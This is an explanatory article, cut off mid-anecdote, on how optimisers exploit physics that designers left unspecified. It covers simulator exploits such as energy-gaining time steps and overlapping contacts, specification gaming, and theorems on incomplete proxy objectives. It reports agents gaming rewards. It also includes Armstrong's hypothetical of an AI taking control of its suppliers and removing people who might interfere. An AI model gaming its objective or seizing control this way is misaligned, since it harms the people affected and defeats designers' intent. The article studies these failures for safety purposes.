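# Physical-world assumptions in AI systems: how learned agents exploit physics that designers never specified

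## What an optimiser is told about the physical world

Physical-world assumptions in AI systems are the facts about matter, motion and machines that designers take for granted when they set a computer to search for a design or a behaviour. The designer writes a program that scores candidates, such as molecules, circuits or ways of walking, and the computer tries many of them and keeps those that score best. For a physical task, the score usually depends on a simulation, and every simulation leaves things out. Since the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation and robotics have found cases where the best-scoring candidate relied on something the simulation had left out.

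William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. His program bred arrangements over successive generations and scored each by its energy in the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, with lower energy counting as better. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports that the energies came out very low, but every atom sat at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled this out. The physicists patched the model to prevent overlapping atoms, and the team ran the search again. The new results had excellent energies but broke a different physical law,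 and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The program had worked as written. Everyone on the project knew that two atoms cannot share a point, but that knowledge did not constrain the search, which had access only to the number the model returned. Physicists check an energy model on realistic arrangements, where atoms keep their distance. But the formula also gives a number for arrangements that never occur, and a search for low numbers can end up at one of these if its number is low. Lehman and colleagues do not print the formula or name the second law, so it is unclear from their account which term failed.

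The carbon story comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and made the people behind each chosen submission co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, but they were selected as the most surprising, so they cannot show how often such things happen. Many of them rest on published papers, but the carbon story has no citation. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 anecdotes from more recent machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, so the second is more an extension of the first than an independent check on it.

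Better-documented work shows the same weakness. Materials scientists now often use machine-learned potentials, which are energy models fitted to data, in place of hand-written formulas. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) reports optimised structures with a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart, compared with about 3.5 ångströms between neighbours in ordinary lead. The likely cause is a "hole" in the energy surface, where the model gives an impossible structure a low energy. These holes do not affect the metal's average behaviour, and they were so small that a separate set of simulations, which samples structures broadly, never landed in one. The optimisation procedure, which moves steadily towards lower energy, still reached them. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic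 potentials* (2026) mentions several studies in which optimisation with general-purpose learned potentials settled on unphysical structures.

Other kinds of search have the same weakness. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for solar-cell structures guided by a language model. The first runs got extremely high scores from designs with tiers that floated unattached in the air, and from designs that exploited the discrete steps in the optics simulator. Punch's physicists gave up after two rounds, but the solar-cell team made patching routine. They ran the search, inspected the top-scoring designs for broken physics, corrected the score or the simulator, and ran the search again.

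### Optimisers, policies and simulators

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the design or behaviour with the highest score. This score is the objective, which researchers call fitness in evolutionary computation and reward in reinforcement learning.

An evolutionary algorithm borrows copying, variation and selection from biology. To evolve a walking controller for a legged robot, an engineer might set up this loop:

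1. Generate a population of random controllers.
2. Run each one in simulation and measure how far the robot travels before it falls. That distance is the fitness.
3. Copy the controllers that travelled farthest, mix their parts and make small random changes.
4. Put the offspring in place of the old population and return to step 2.

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error while an agent acts. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a version that runs on a real four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms:

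1. The robot's sensors and an overhead camera supply 24 numbers: the angle and speed of each of eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and its heading relative to the goal.
2. The policy turns these into eight commands, one target position per joint, and the motors carry them out.
3. The camera locates the robot again, and a program computes the reward, rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ. Here pₜ is the robot's position on the floor and uₜ is an arrow of length one in the wanted direction. Movement along the arrow earns reward, movement against it costs reward, and sideways movement counts for nothing.
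4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour actions that lead to more reward, and the loop starts again.

The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ, a number such as 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. One robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Its reward formula measures progress across a floor and has no term for legs, balance or walking, but walking happened to produce progress on that robot.

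The transition model is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. It determines where the robot ends up between the command in step 2 and the measurement in step 3. For a real robot, this rule is physics itself. A simulator is a program that takes the place of real physics. It computes the forces on each body part, moves everything forward by a short time step, deals with any collisions and repeats. MuJoCo, which Lupu and colleagues used for the simulated twin of their robot, is a common simulator.

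A transition model can also be learned from data, and it is then called a world model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one for a quadruped called ANYmal D. A neural network takes the last 32 states of the robot and the commands sent to its joints, and predicts the next state as a list of 45 numbers. It then takes its own prediction as input and predicts again. A policy can train on a hundred of these predictions, which cover two seconds of walking, without any equation of motion.

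### Where physics enters

The specification is everything the optimiser receives: the objective, the explicit constraints and the environment in which candidates are scored. People who play a game or do a job respect many other limits out of common sense, but an agent, as Dharna and colleagues point out, faces only the limits that somebody implemented. Physics can enter the specification through any of its three parts.

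The simulator's equations are the most obvious source of an optimiser's information about the physical world. Lupu and colleagues measured the friction between foot and floor by tilting a plate with the robot on it, which gave a coefficient of 0.6. They estimated the stiffness of the joints by pressing a leg down on a kitchen scale, a tenth of a radian at a time. They put both numbers into the simulation. They also noticed that their cheaper motor reacted one time step late, but they left this delay out, so a policy trained in the simulation never encounters it. A world model learns from recordings instead of using hand-written equations. The file that Singh analysed holds 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, in which the robot never falls, so a network trained on it has no example of a fall to learn from.

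The objective and its constraints can also encode assumptions about physics. The standard simulated Ant robot earns reward for staying upright and pays a penalty for large actions, which are crude substitutes for a body that can topple and motors that consume energy. In the usual test for a simulated two-legged walker, the trial ends once the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule, the agent immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The height rule had made the agent walk on its feet, although the designers had never stated that requirement.

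The third place is hardware. When candidates run on a physical device, all of physics applies without anyone having to write it down. Lupu and colleagues saw their robot wear holes in its feet and grind dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction as training went on. Few people would have thought to simulate that. Running on hardware leaves no simulator to exploit, but it exposes the search to every influence in the room, including those the designer has never thought about.

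From these routes come four mechanisms, and Dharna and colleagues have a case of each:

- An omitted limit: in a simulated game of hide-and-seek the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it for ever.
- An error in simulated physics: in the same game agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so the seekers climbed on boxes and "surfed" over to the hiders.
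- A real effect the designer did not consider: a circuit that should have generated its own steady signal picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified those.
- An error in learned physics: in a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, a player moved in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which the real game does not allow.

The carbon search could count as an omitted limit, because the model lacked a rule against overlapping atoms, or as an error in simulated physics, because it gave the wrong energy at zero distance. The hide-and-seek researchers faced a similar choice with the endless field, and they added both walls to the simulator and a penalty in the reward for straying too far. The radio differs more from the other cases because its physics was real and the designers were wrong about what could affect the circuit.

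### One robot, four failures

Several terms for these failures overlap, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company trains a four-legged robot in simulation to carry parcels across a warehouse, and scores it by how far its body travels in twenty seconds.

Suppose a robot carrying a parcel is scored on its speed but not on whether it keeps the parcel. It tips the parcel off its back and runs, because it is faster without the weight. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Even if the simulation is perfect, the real robot will drop the parcel too and earn the same score.

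Suppose the simulator handles collisions badly. When the robot vibrates its feet against the floor, each faulty collision pushes it forward, and it slides across the simulated warehouse. On real concrete, the same motion only makes it shake in place. This is a simulator exploit, a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator departs from real physics.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation, at its core, as a model ranking two policies in the wrong order. If a simulated warehouse floor has too much grip, a fast trot may beat a careful walk in simulation but slip and lose to it in the real warehouse. Both gaits may look normal, so watching the simulation might not reveal the error. The definition compares two accounts of the physics under one objective, whereas the paper's definition of reward hacking compares two objectives under the same physics.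 An inflated score alone does not count as model exploitation. If both gaits cover a fifth less ground in reality but the trot still wins, the simulation has overstated performance but picked the right gait. The Open Ant shows that real rankings can change across the reality gap, the difference between performance in simulation and on the machine. When Lupu and colleagues tried ten simulated policies on the physical robot, the best in simulation came sixth.

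Finally, the robot trains on dry concrete, then falls on a wet loading ramp. This is an ordinary failure to generalise. The simulation was right about dry concrete, the robot kept hold of its parcel, and the search did not select the fault, because falling on wet ramps never raised a score. The search selected the shivering feet because they did raise the score, and a longer search would have had more chances to find them. Both problems can occur together in a world model, where the network fails to generalise beyond its recordings and the optimiser then drifts towards whichever of those failures raise the score.

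Researchers classify simulator exploits differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a simulator bug as a separate fault, recognisable by impossible behaviour. Dharna and colleagues classify both flawed rewards and under-constrained environments as reward hacking, and call the boundary between the two fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so every simulator exploit is a case of specification gaming. This broad sense is the more useful one for physical assumptions. In reply to the objection that simulator bugs cannot matter in the real world, where there is no simulator, they give the example of a traffic-directing system built on the assumption that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Such an assumption need not be explicit in the design. They think it is more likely a detail that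 never occurred to the designer, and that a sufficiently clever agent could find it.

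## Why quantities left out of the objective are pushed to extremes

Designers leave most physical facts out of a specification, and many of these omissions do no harm. A walking robot's simulator usually omits the colour of the floor, for example, which gives no gait an advantage. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the omissions that do cause trouble. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too.

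The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford republished the claim with the argument around it. Russell was mainly concerned about a highly capable decision-maker with access to the internet and much of the world's infrastructure, which could affect humanity irreversibly, but the claim also covers far less capable optimisers. Russell gave no proof of it, and the word "often" doesn't specify when it holds.

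Whether an unscored quantity is pushed to an extreme depends on how it is connected to the scored ones. Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed ten kilograms of battery and bumper combined, and is scored on its driving range. The best design has ten kilograms of battery and no bumper. Nothing in the score favours thin bumpers, but every kilogram of bumper displaces a kilogram of battery. If the bumper had its own weight allowance and its weight did not affect the range, every bumper would score the same, so the search would not favour a smaller one.

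### What happens when a constraint disappears

Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, make this more exact. Suppose an engineer wants to minimise a cost f(x), such as the time a manoeuvre takes, while keeping a physical quantity g(x), such as the grip it demands from the tyres, at or below a limit c. Without the limit, f must be level in every direction at its lowest point, since otherwise a small move one way or the other would improve it. A constraint can forbid some of those moves, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. The best permitted solution may then lie right at the limit, where f still slopes down towards the forbidden side. At that point the slopes balance:

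∇f(x*) + λ∇g(x*) = 0, with λ ≥ 0.

Here x* is the best permitted solution, and the gradients ∇f and ∇g point in the directions where f and g rise fastest. λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the engineer raises c by a small amount, the best achievable f falls by about λ times that amount. A limit that makes no difference to the solution has λ = 0.

Without the constraint, the term λ∇g no longer balances the slope of f at x*. The downhill direction there is −∇f, which equals λ∇g, so the search moves straight across the limit that was removed. The slope is steeper if λ was larger.

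Suppose we minimize f(x) = ½h(x − m)², a bowl with its lowest point at m and curvature h, subject to the limit x ≤ c, with c below m. The multiplier is λ = h(m − c). Removing the limit moves the solution from c to m, a distance of λ/h. Among bowls of equal curvature, the solution moves furthest where the multiplier was largest. In a shallow bowl, even a constraint with a small multiplier can hold back a long move. If f is a straight slope, it has no lowest point, and the solution keeps moving until it reaches another limit. A page from If Anyone Builds It, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, links Russell's claim to linear programming, the theory of such straight-sloped problems. If a linear problem has a best solution and its permitted region has corners, at least one best solution lies at a corner. Removing a limit can move that corner a long way.

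The same algebra applies whether an engineer forgets a limit or a preference. In well-behaved (convex) problems, the constrained optimum x* also minimises f + λg without the constraint. An engineer who forgets the limit on g has in effect given g a weight of zero in the objective instead of the correct weight, λ.

### A cart that brakes too late

A cart must cover 10 metres and stop at a wall in the least possible time. Its motor can accelerate it at 4 m/s². The designer's model allows braking at 50 m/s², which the brakes might deliver if the tyres never slipped. Real tyres slip, and with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.8, the floor can slow the cart by at most 0.8 × 9.81 = 7.85 m/s².

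The fastest plan is to accelerate and then brake as hard as possible, because coasting or gentle braking wastes time. For a distance D, acceleration a, braking limit b and top speed v, the accelerating and braking distances add up to D, so v²/2a + v²/2b = D. The total time is T = √(2D(1/a + 1/b)). The multiplier of the braking limit is −dT/db = D/(Tb²), in seconds saved for each extra m/s² of braking.

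| Braking limit | Braking starts at | Top speed | Best time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s² (model without grip) | 9.26 m | 8.6 m/s | 2.32 s | 0.002 |
| 7.85 m/s² (dry floor) | 6.62 m | 7.3 m/s | 2.75 s | 0.059 |
| 5 m/s² (wet floor) | 5.56 m | 6.7 m/s | 3.00 s | 0.133 |

By the model's calculation, its plan is 0.4 seconds faster than the correct plan for a dry floor. On the real floor, the cart begins to brake 74 centimetres from the wall, loses little speed and hits the wall at about 7.9 m/s (28 km/h). The score does not reflect the collision, because in the model the cart stops exactly at the wall.

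Leaving out grip has a larger effect on the wet floor, where the constraint's multiplier is more than twice as large. The braking point shifts by 3.7 metres instead of 2.6. The multiplier is only accurate for small changes, because each further increase in braking saves less time than the one before. The 42 m/s² of imaginary extra braking saves only 0.4 seconds in total, compared with the 2.5 seconds predicted by a multiplier of 0.059 seconds per m/s².

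Grip also limits acceleration, but leaving it out does no harm during the first 6 metres, even though it causes a crash at the end of the run. The motor can produce only 4 m/s², well below what the dry floor allows, so the grip limit has a multiplier of zero over that distance.

Removing the 50 m/s² limit as well would bring the time close to 2.24 seconds but never down to it, because an instant stop would require infinite braking. Small errors also matter, because the best plan uses all the braking the model permits. If the designer had set the limit at 9 m/s² instead of 7.85, the plan would be only 0.06 seconds faster in the model, and the cart would still hit the wall at 2.7 m/s. A cautious driver who always brakes at 4 m/s² takes 3.16 seconds and stops safely on either floor, even if the driver believes the limit is 50 m/s². The false figure is both an error in the transition model and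 an omitted limit, but it does no damage until a search uses it.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The cart's designer had the right goal and left out a physical limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the reverse case. Their robot obeys every physical limit, but its objective leaves out some of what people value. The model has these parts:

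- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them.
- The robot can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with each attribute, so all the attributes compete for the same resources.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's proxy objective rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and contains nothing about the rest. These are the unmentioned attributes.
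- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and utility is the sum of the four scores. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy objective, which the system optimizes, includes only revenue and engagement.

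Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no score can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility ends at 14.1, lower than it started.

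Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase the proxy, so it would not have settled. This result alone does not imply disaster, because people might find the minimum tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, full optimisation of the proxy brings utility down to u or below if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

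The proof uses the same exchange of resources. Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state frees resources that can be used to raise an attribute in the proxy. The unmentioned attribute's minimum is low enough to allow this, and the new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. A robot that pushes the proxy to its highest value must therefore end up with utility below u, whatever algorithm it uses. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, one can construct a proxy that the robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to u or better.

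These assumptions are strong. Every attribute must draw on the shared resources, some floor must be very low, and the robot must optimise without end. Even the content example does not fully meet them. The squares of its scores can add up to at most 100, so utility can never drop below −20, and raising a negative score frees resources instead of using them. The example shows utility rising and then falling, but it cannot produce an unlimited loss.

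The fall in utility usually comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. In the content example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first initially raises utility. At the best state, all four sensitivities equal 0.1, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the resource limit. Raising the limit from 100 to 101 would therefore raise the best utility by about 0.1. Beyond that state, moving more resources to revenue and engagement lowers utility.

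### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose freezing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the robot must keep them at their starting values, a suitably built proxy equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But there may be no gain to make. In the content example, diversity and well-being at 7 use up almost all the resources, so with both frozen the system can never improve on 16. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A designer who has forgotten about tyre grip, for example, will not list it among the attributes to freeze.

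Another remedy is to have a person watch the robot and either replace its proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot wastes no resources. Then, if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, changes near the current state that raise the proxy also raise utility. The person updates the proxy as the sensitivities change, and the robot must move slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the content example, this guarantee lasts until all four scores reach 5, where the robot should stop.

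In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best state if U is concave and C is convex. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and all other attributes stay fixed. The content system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility to 18, and then trade well-being for engagement, which raises utility to 20.

Engineers already use something like the interactive remedy when they test a machine gently before running it at full power. At low speed the cart would skid a little, and its designer could correct the braking figure before anything broke. A search in simulation includes no such gentle tests on the real floor, so the cart could crash the first time it runs the finished plan there.

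Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes a deeper change, which is that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine would generally avoid changing attributes of the world whose value to people it does not know. This helps more when designers have left out a preference than when they have left out some physics. A cart could learn correctly that people want it to stop at the wall and still crash because its model of how rubber grips concrete is wrong.

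### Partial weight and wrong weight

An objective can be incomplete without leaving a quantity out entirely. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and proves that a policy can be optimal for the training reward but suboptimal for the true one. This is a much weaker conclusion than unlimited loss, since a slightly suboptimal policy may be acceptable.

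*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort between measured and unmeasured qualities. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's true goal, so the unmeasured qualities keep some weight and may still get some effort, though too little. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. If the evaluation and the true goal have equal influence, the measured quality gets 80 per cent of the effort and the other gets 20. If the evaluation has nine times as much influence, the split is 99 to 1. An evolutionary algorithm that scores carts by time alone lacks even this protection, because it gives tyre grip no weight.

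A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with missing attributes, when a proxy might depend on every attribute but in too simple a way. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which such a proxy can be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives human value to its minimum. They use a railway junction, where an agent controls two switches, to show that a single error can be enough to cause the worst outcome. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a collision. If the agent agrees about the first three but rates the collision at 1, it will choose the collision. However, the example gives no reason to think that training would produce this error.

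### When an omitted variable stays where it is

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has questioned whether Russell's claim is as obvious as it sounds. He accepts that it is likely to hold when the objective pushes the scored variables to unusual values. In his example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional production, 15 by efficient production, 30 by new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world industry and 10⁶⁰ by conquering the world. An AI with the objective of making as many as possible would score best by conquering the world, but one with the objective of making exactly 15 could use efficient production and seems to have little reason to disturb anything else.

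Armstrong then shows that a modest target can bring the problem back. Let w be the number of widgets and let the score be −(w − 15)². In a world with random disturbances, the expected score is

−(E[w] − 15)² − Var(w),

where E[w] is the average output and Var(w) is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Ordinary production can make the first term zero. Suppose output then averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, so that the expected score is −4. The AI can still improve the score by making output steadier, and a variance close to zero is itself an extreme value. Armstrong suggests that this could lead the AI to build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who might interfere.

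How far an omitted quantity is pushed depends on the actions available. A controller that can only adjust the speed of a conveyor belt will soon reach the lowest variance it can achieve. But the same pattern appears on a small scale in ordinary machines. A score that penalises a robot arm for every deviation from a set position favours ever faster corrections, which can increase motor heat and gear wear without affecting the score.

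Other omitted variables stay harmless for simpler reasons. The colour of the cart affects neither its speed nor its use of any limited resource, so an evolutionary algorithm may change it at random, but selection does not push it towards either end of the spectrum. This case falls outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes that every attribute uses shared resources. Wheel size does affect the cart's time. Very small wheels limit its top speed and very large ones weaken its thrust, so the search settles on a moderate size. Where extreme size does not worsen the score, the result can be absurd, as when an optical design program produced a lens 20 metres thick.

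Omitted variables can also stay at safe values because they normally move together with scored ones. Armstrong gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no mention of acceleration limits, traffic rules or the passengers' survival. On ordinary trips, fast and safe driving overlap enough that these omissions do not matter, but the overlap weakens as the optimisation becomes more extreme or the surroundings less familiar.

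If a car learns the goals missing from its objective by watching human drivers, and none of the recorded trips includes a fatal crash or a driver who slows down to avoid one, the recordings contain no evidence that survival matters. Recordings can also omit physical limits. If the drivers never brake harder than 4 m/s², the car cannot learn from them that its tyres slip at 7.85 m/s².

Weak optimisation offers some protection as well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour remains safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there. They also prove that the right limit on capability produces valuable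 results, much as the content system does best if it stops halfway. Finding that limit is harder, because the proxy is still rising when the four scores reach 5, and a designer who watches only the proxy sees no reason to stop.

Finally, a real optimiser may be unable to reach the extreme values. Textbook optimisation lets a variable take any permitted value at any time, but in the physical world some states can't be reached from others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require each step of the robot's path to be feasible, but they also assume that the path eventually takes the proxy to its highest value. This obstacle largely disappears in a simulator, where every candidate starts from a fresh copy of the world and the search can test a cart that brakes at 50 m/s² as easily as one that brakes at 5 m/s².

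## Exploiting errors in simulated motion and contact

A physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, approximates continuous motion in short time steps, and this method does not guarantee that energy stays constant. A body can gain energy while moving freely, because the engine treats a changing force as constant during each step, or in a collision, because the engine detects the contact late. Both errors are usually too small to notice in ordinary motion, but a search that rewards speed or height will favour motions that make them large.

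### Energy from the time step

The simplest way to advance time is the explicit Euler method, which takes the speed and the force at the start of a step and holds both constant until the end. Its error is easy to calculate for a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed and h the length of a step in seconds. The spring pulls the weight back with an acceleration of ω²x, where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second (6.3 rad/s is about one full oscillation a second). One step is then:

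xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h ω² xₙ

A weight of mass m has energy E = ½m(v² + ω²x²). After substituting the new x and v and multiplying out, the terms that contain x times v cancel, which leaves

Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + ω²h²) Eₙ.

The simulated spring gains energy at every step, regardless of the weight's position or direction of motion, whereas a real spring would keep its energy. With a step of 0.01 s and ω = 10 rad/s, the gain is 1 per cent per step, and after one second the weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with. At 50 rad/s, about eight oscillations a second, the gain is 25 per cent per step.

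In water, however, drag removes energy. If it does so at a rate c, each step multiplies the energy, averaged over an oscillation, by 1 − ch + ω²h². Oscillations grow if ω²h is greater than c, and slower ones die out. The last column of the table uses c = 1 per second, which in real water would leave 37 per cent of the energy after one second.

| Oscillation | Growth per step, no drag | Energy after 1 s, no drag | Energy after 1 s, with drag |
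|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 1.0025 | 1.28 times | 0.47 times |
| 10 rad/s | 1.01 | 2.7 times | 1.00 times |
| 50 rad/s | 1.25 | 4.9 billion times | 2.2 billion times |

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Lehman and colleagues report that when he first tried to breed swimmers, his simulator used an Euler method that worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in faster motion. A test with slow paddling would therefore have shown roughly the right behaviour. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

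The twitching may have been quick because, in the formula, the gain per step rises with the square of the frequency. The parts were probably small because small parts can change direction faster. In Sims's creatures, muscle strength grew with a part's cross-section and mass grew with its volume. A part half as long in every direction had a quarter of the strength and an eighth of the mass, so its muscle could accelerate it twice as hard. The same kind of error affects any part that swings back and forth, though a limb is not a spring and the table does not reconstruct Sims's simulator. At 50 rad/s, a twitch of five steps would triple the energy, though no joint could keep gaining energy for a whole second.

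One fix that takes little computation is to calculate the new speed first and move the weight using that instead of the old speed. The energy of the frictionless spring then rises and falls within each oscillation but doesn't build up, as long as ωh stays below 2. Sims moved to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error grows. Shorter steps also help with explicit Euler. At 10 rad/s, shortening the step to 0.001 s reduces the energy gain over one second from 170 per cent to about 11 per cent, but the computer has to calculate ten times as many steps.

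That computing time matters when a search has to test thousands of candidates. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system around 2000 with a commercial physics engine. They typically bred 300 creatures at a time for 50 to 100 generations and simulated each creature for 10 to 50 seconds. With a time step of 0.05 s, a run took four to eight hours on an ordinary PC. Some creatures moved too violently for the engine to handle at that step, and numerical errors built up until their body parts flew off in random directions.

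Taylor and Massey kept the long time step and added checks. They stopped a trial if the engine issued too many warnings about a creature, or if the creature reached speeds typical of an explosion. They expected to need such checks with any engine then available, because evolution would almost inevitably run into its weaknesses. These checks catch a creature that explodes, but they would probably miss a swimmer that gains a little energy with each stroke and ends up 10 per cent too fast.

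### Energy from overlapping bodies

Many engines let bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart. One common method treats the contact as a stiff spring that pushes harder as the overlap deepens.

Suppose a 1 kg body falls towards the floor at 2 m/s, with 2 J of kinetic energy, and the contact spring has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. If time were continuous, the spring would start to slow the body at first touch and stop it after 6 mm, when it had stored exactly those 2 J. But the engine checks for contact only every 0.01 s. If the body is just above the floor at one check, there is no overlap, so the engine applies no force, and by the next check the body is 2 cm deep in the floor, still travelling at 2 m/s. A spring compressed by 2 cm holds ½ × 100,000 × 0.02² = 20 J, even though the body did no work to compress it.

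If the engine calculates the rebound accurately from there, the spring returns its 20 J and the body leaves with 22 J, at 6.6 m/s. A coarse calculation can add even more energy. The spring pushes with 2,000 N at that depth, and if the engine applies this force for a whole 0.01 s step, the body's velocity changes by 20 m/s. It then leaves the floor at 18 m/s with 162 J.

The gain depends on timing. A body level with the floor at a check gains no energy from the delay, while one just above it gains the full 20 J. In the worst case, the energy in the spring is kh²/m times the energy of the fall, where k is the contact stiffness and m is the mass. This ratio is ω²h² again, where ω = √(k/m) is the rate at which the body would bounce on the contact spring, and here it equals 10. Doubling the time step quadruples the ratio, and lighter bodies and stiffer floors also raise it.

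Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step by a rule of thumb that gave robots with more cells a shorter step, on the assumption that they were less stable. As Lehman and colleagues describe, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells out again, and the energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

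Sims's swimmers evolved motions that a fixed time step simulated inaccurately. In Cheney's simulation, the time step depended on the shape of the robots' bodies, so the search could also change the accuracy of the physics by changing their shape.

Cheney's team increased the damping when cells touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated to reduce sinking. The simulator described in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012) advances by the largest time step it calculates to be stable and lets users damp collisions on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the documentation, damping values above 1 may themselves make the simulation unstable.

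Sims had met a related fault when he bred creatures for jumping. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it high into the air. Lehman and colleagues do not identify the error. Overlap energy could explain part of it, but two parts of a body that push each other apart cannot by themselves lift its centre of mass. Either one of the parts also kicked the ground, or the collision code applied forces that were not equal and opposite. Once Sims had patched these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. (His tall creatures that simply fell over needed no error in the simulator.)

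### Faults in stored numbers, walls and forces

Some exploits do not depend on the length of the time step. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the gear that stops aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the controller varies the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without overstraining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately found nearly perfect controllers, even for heavy bombers.

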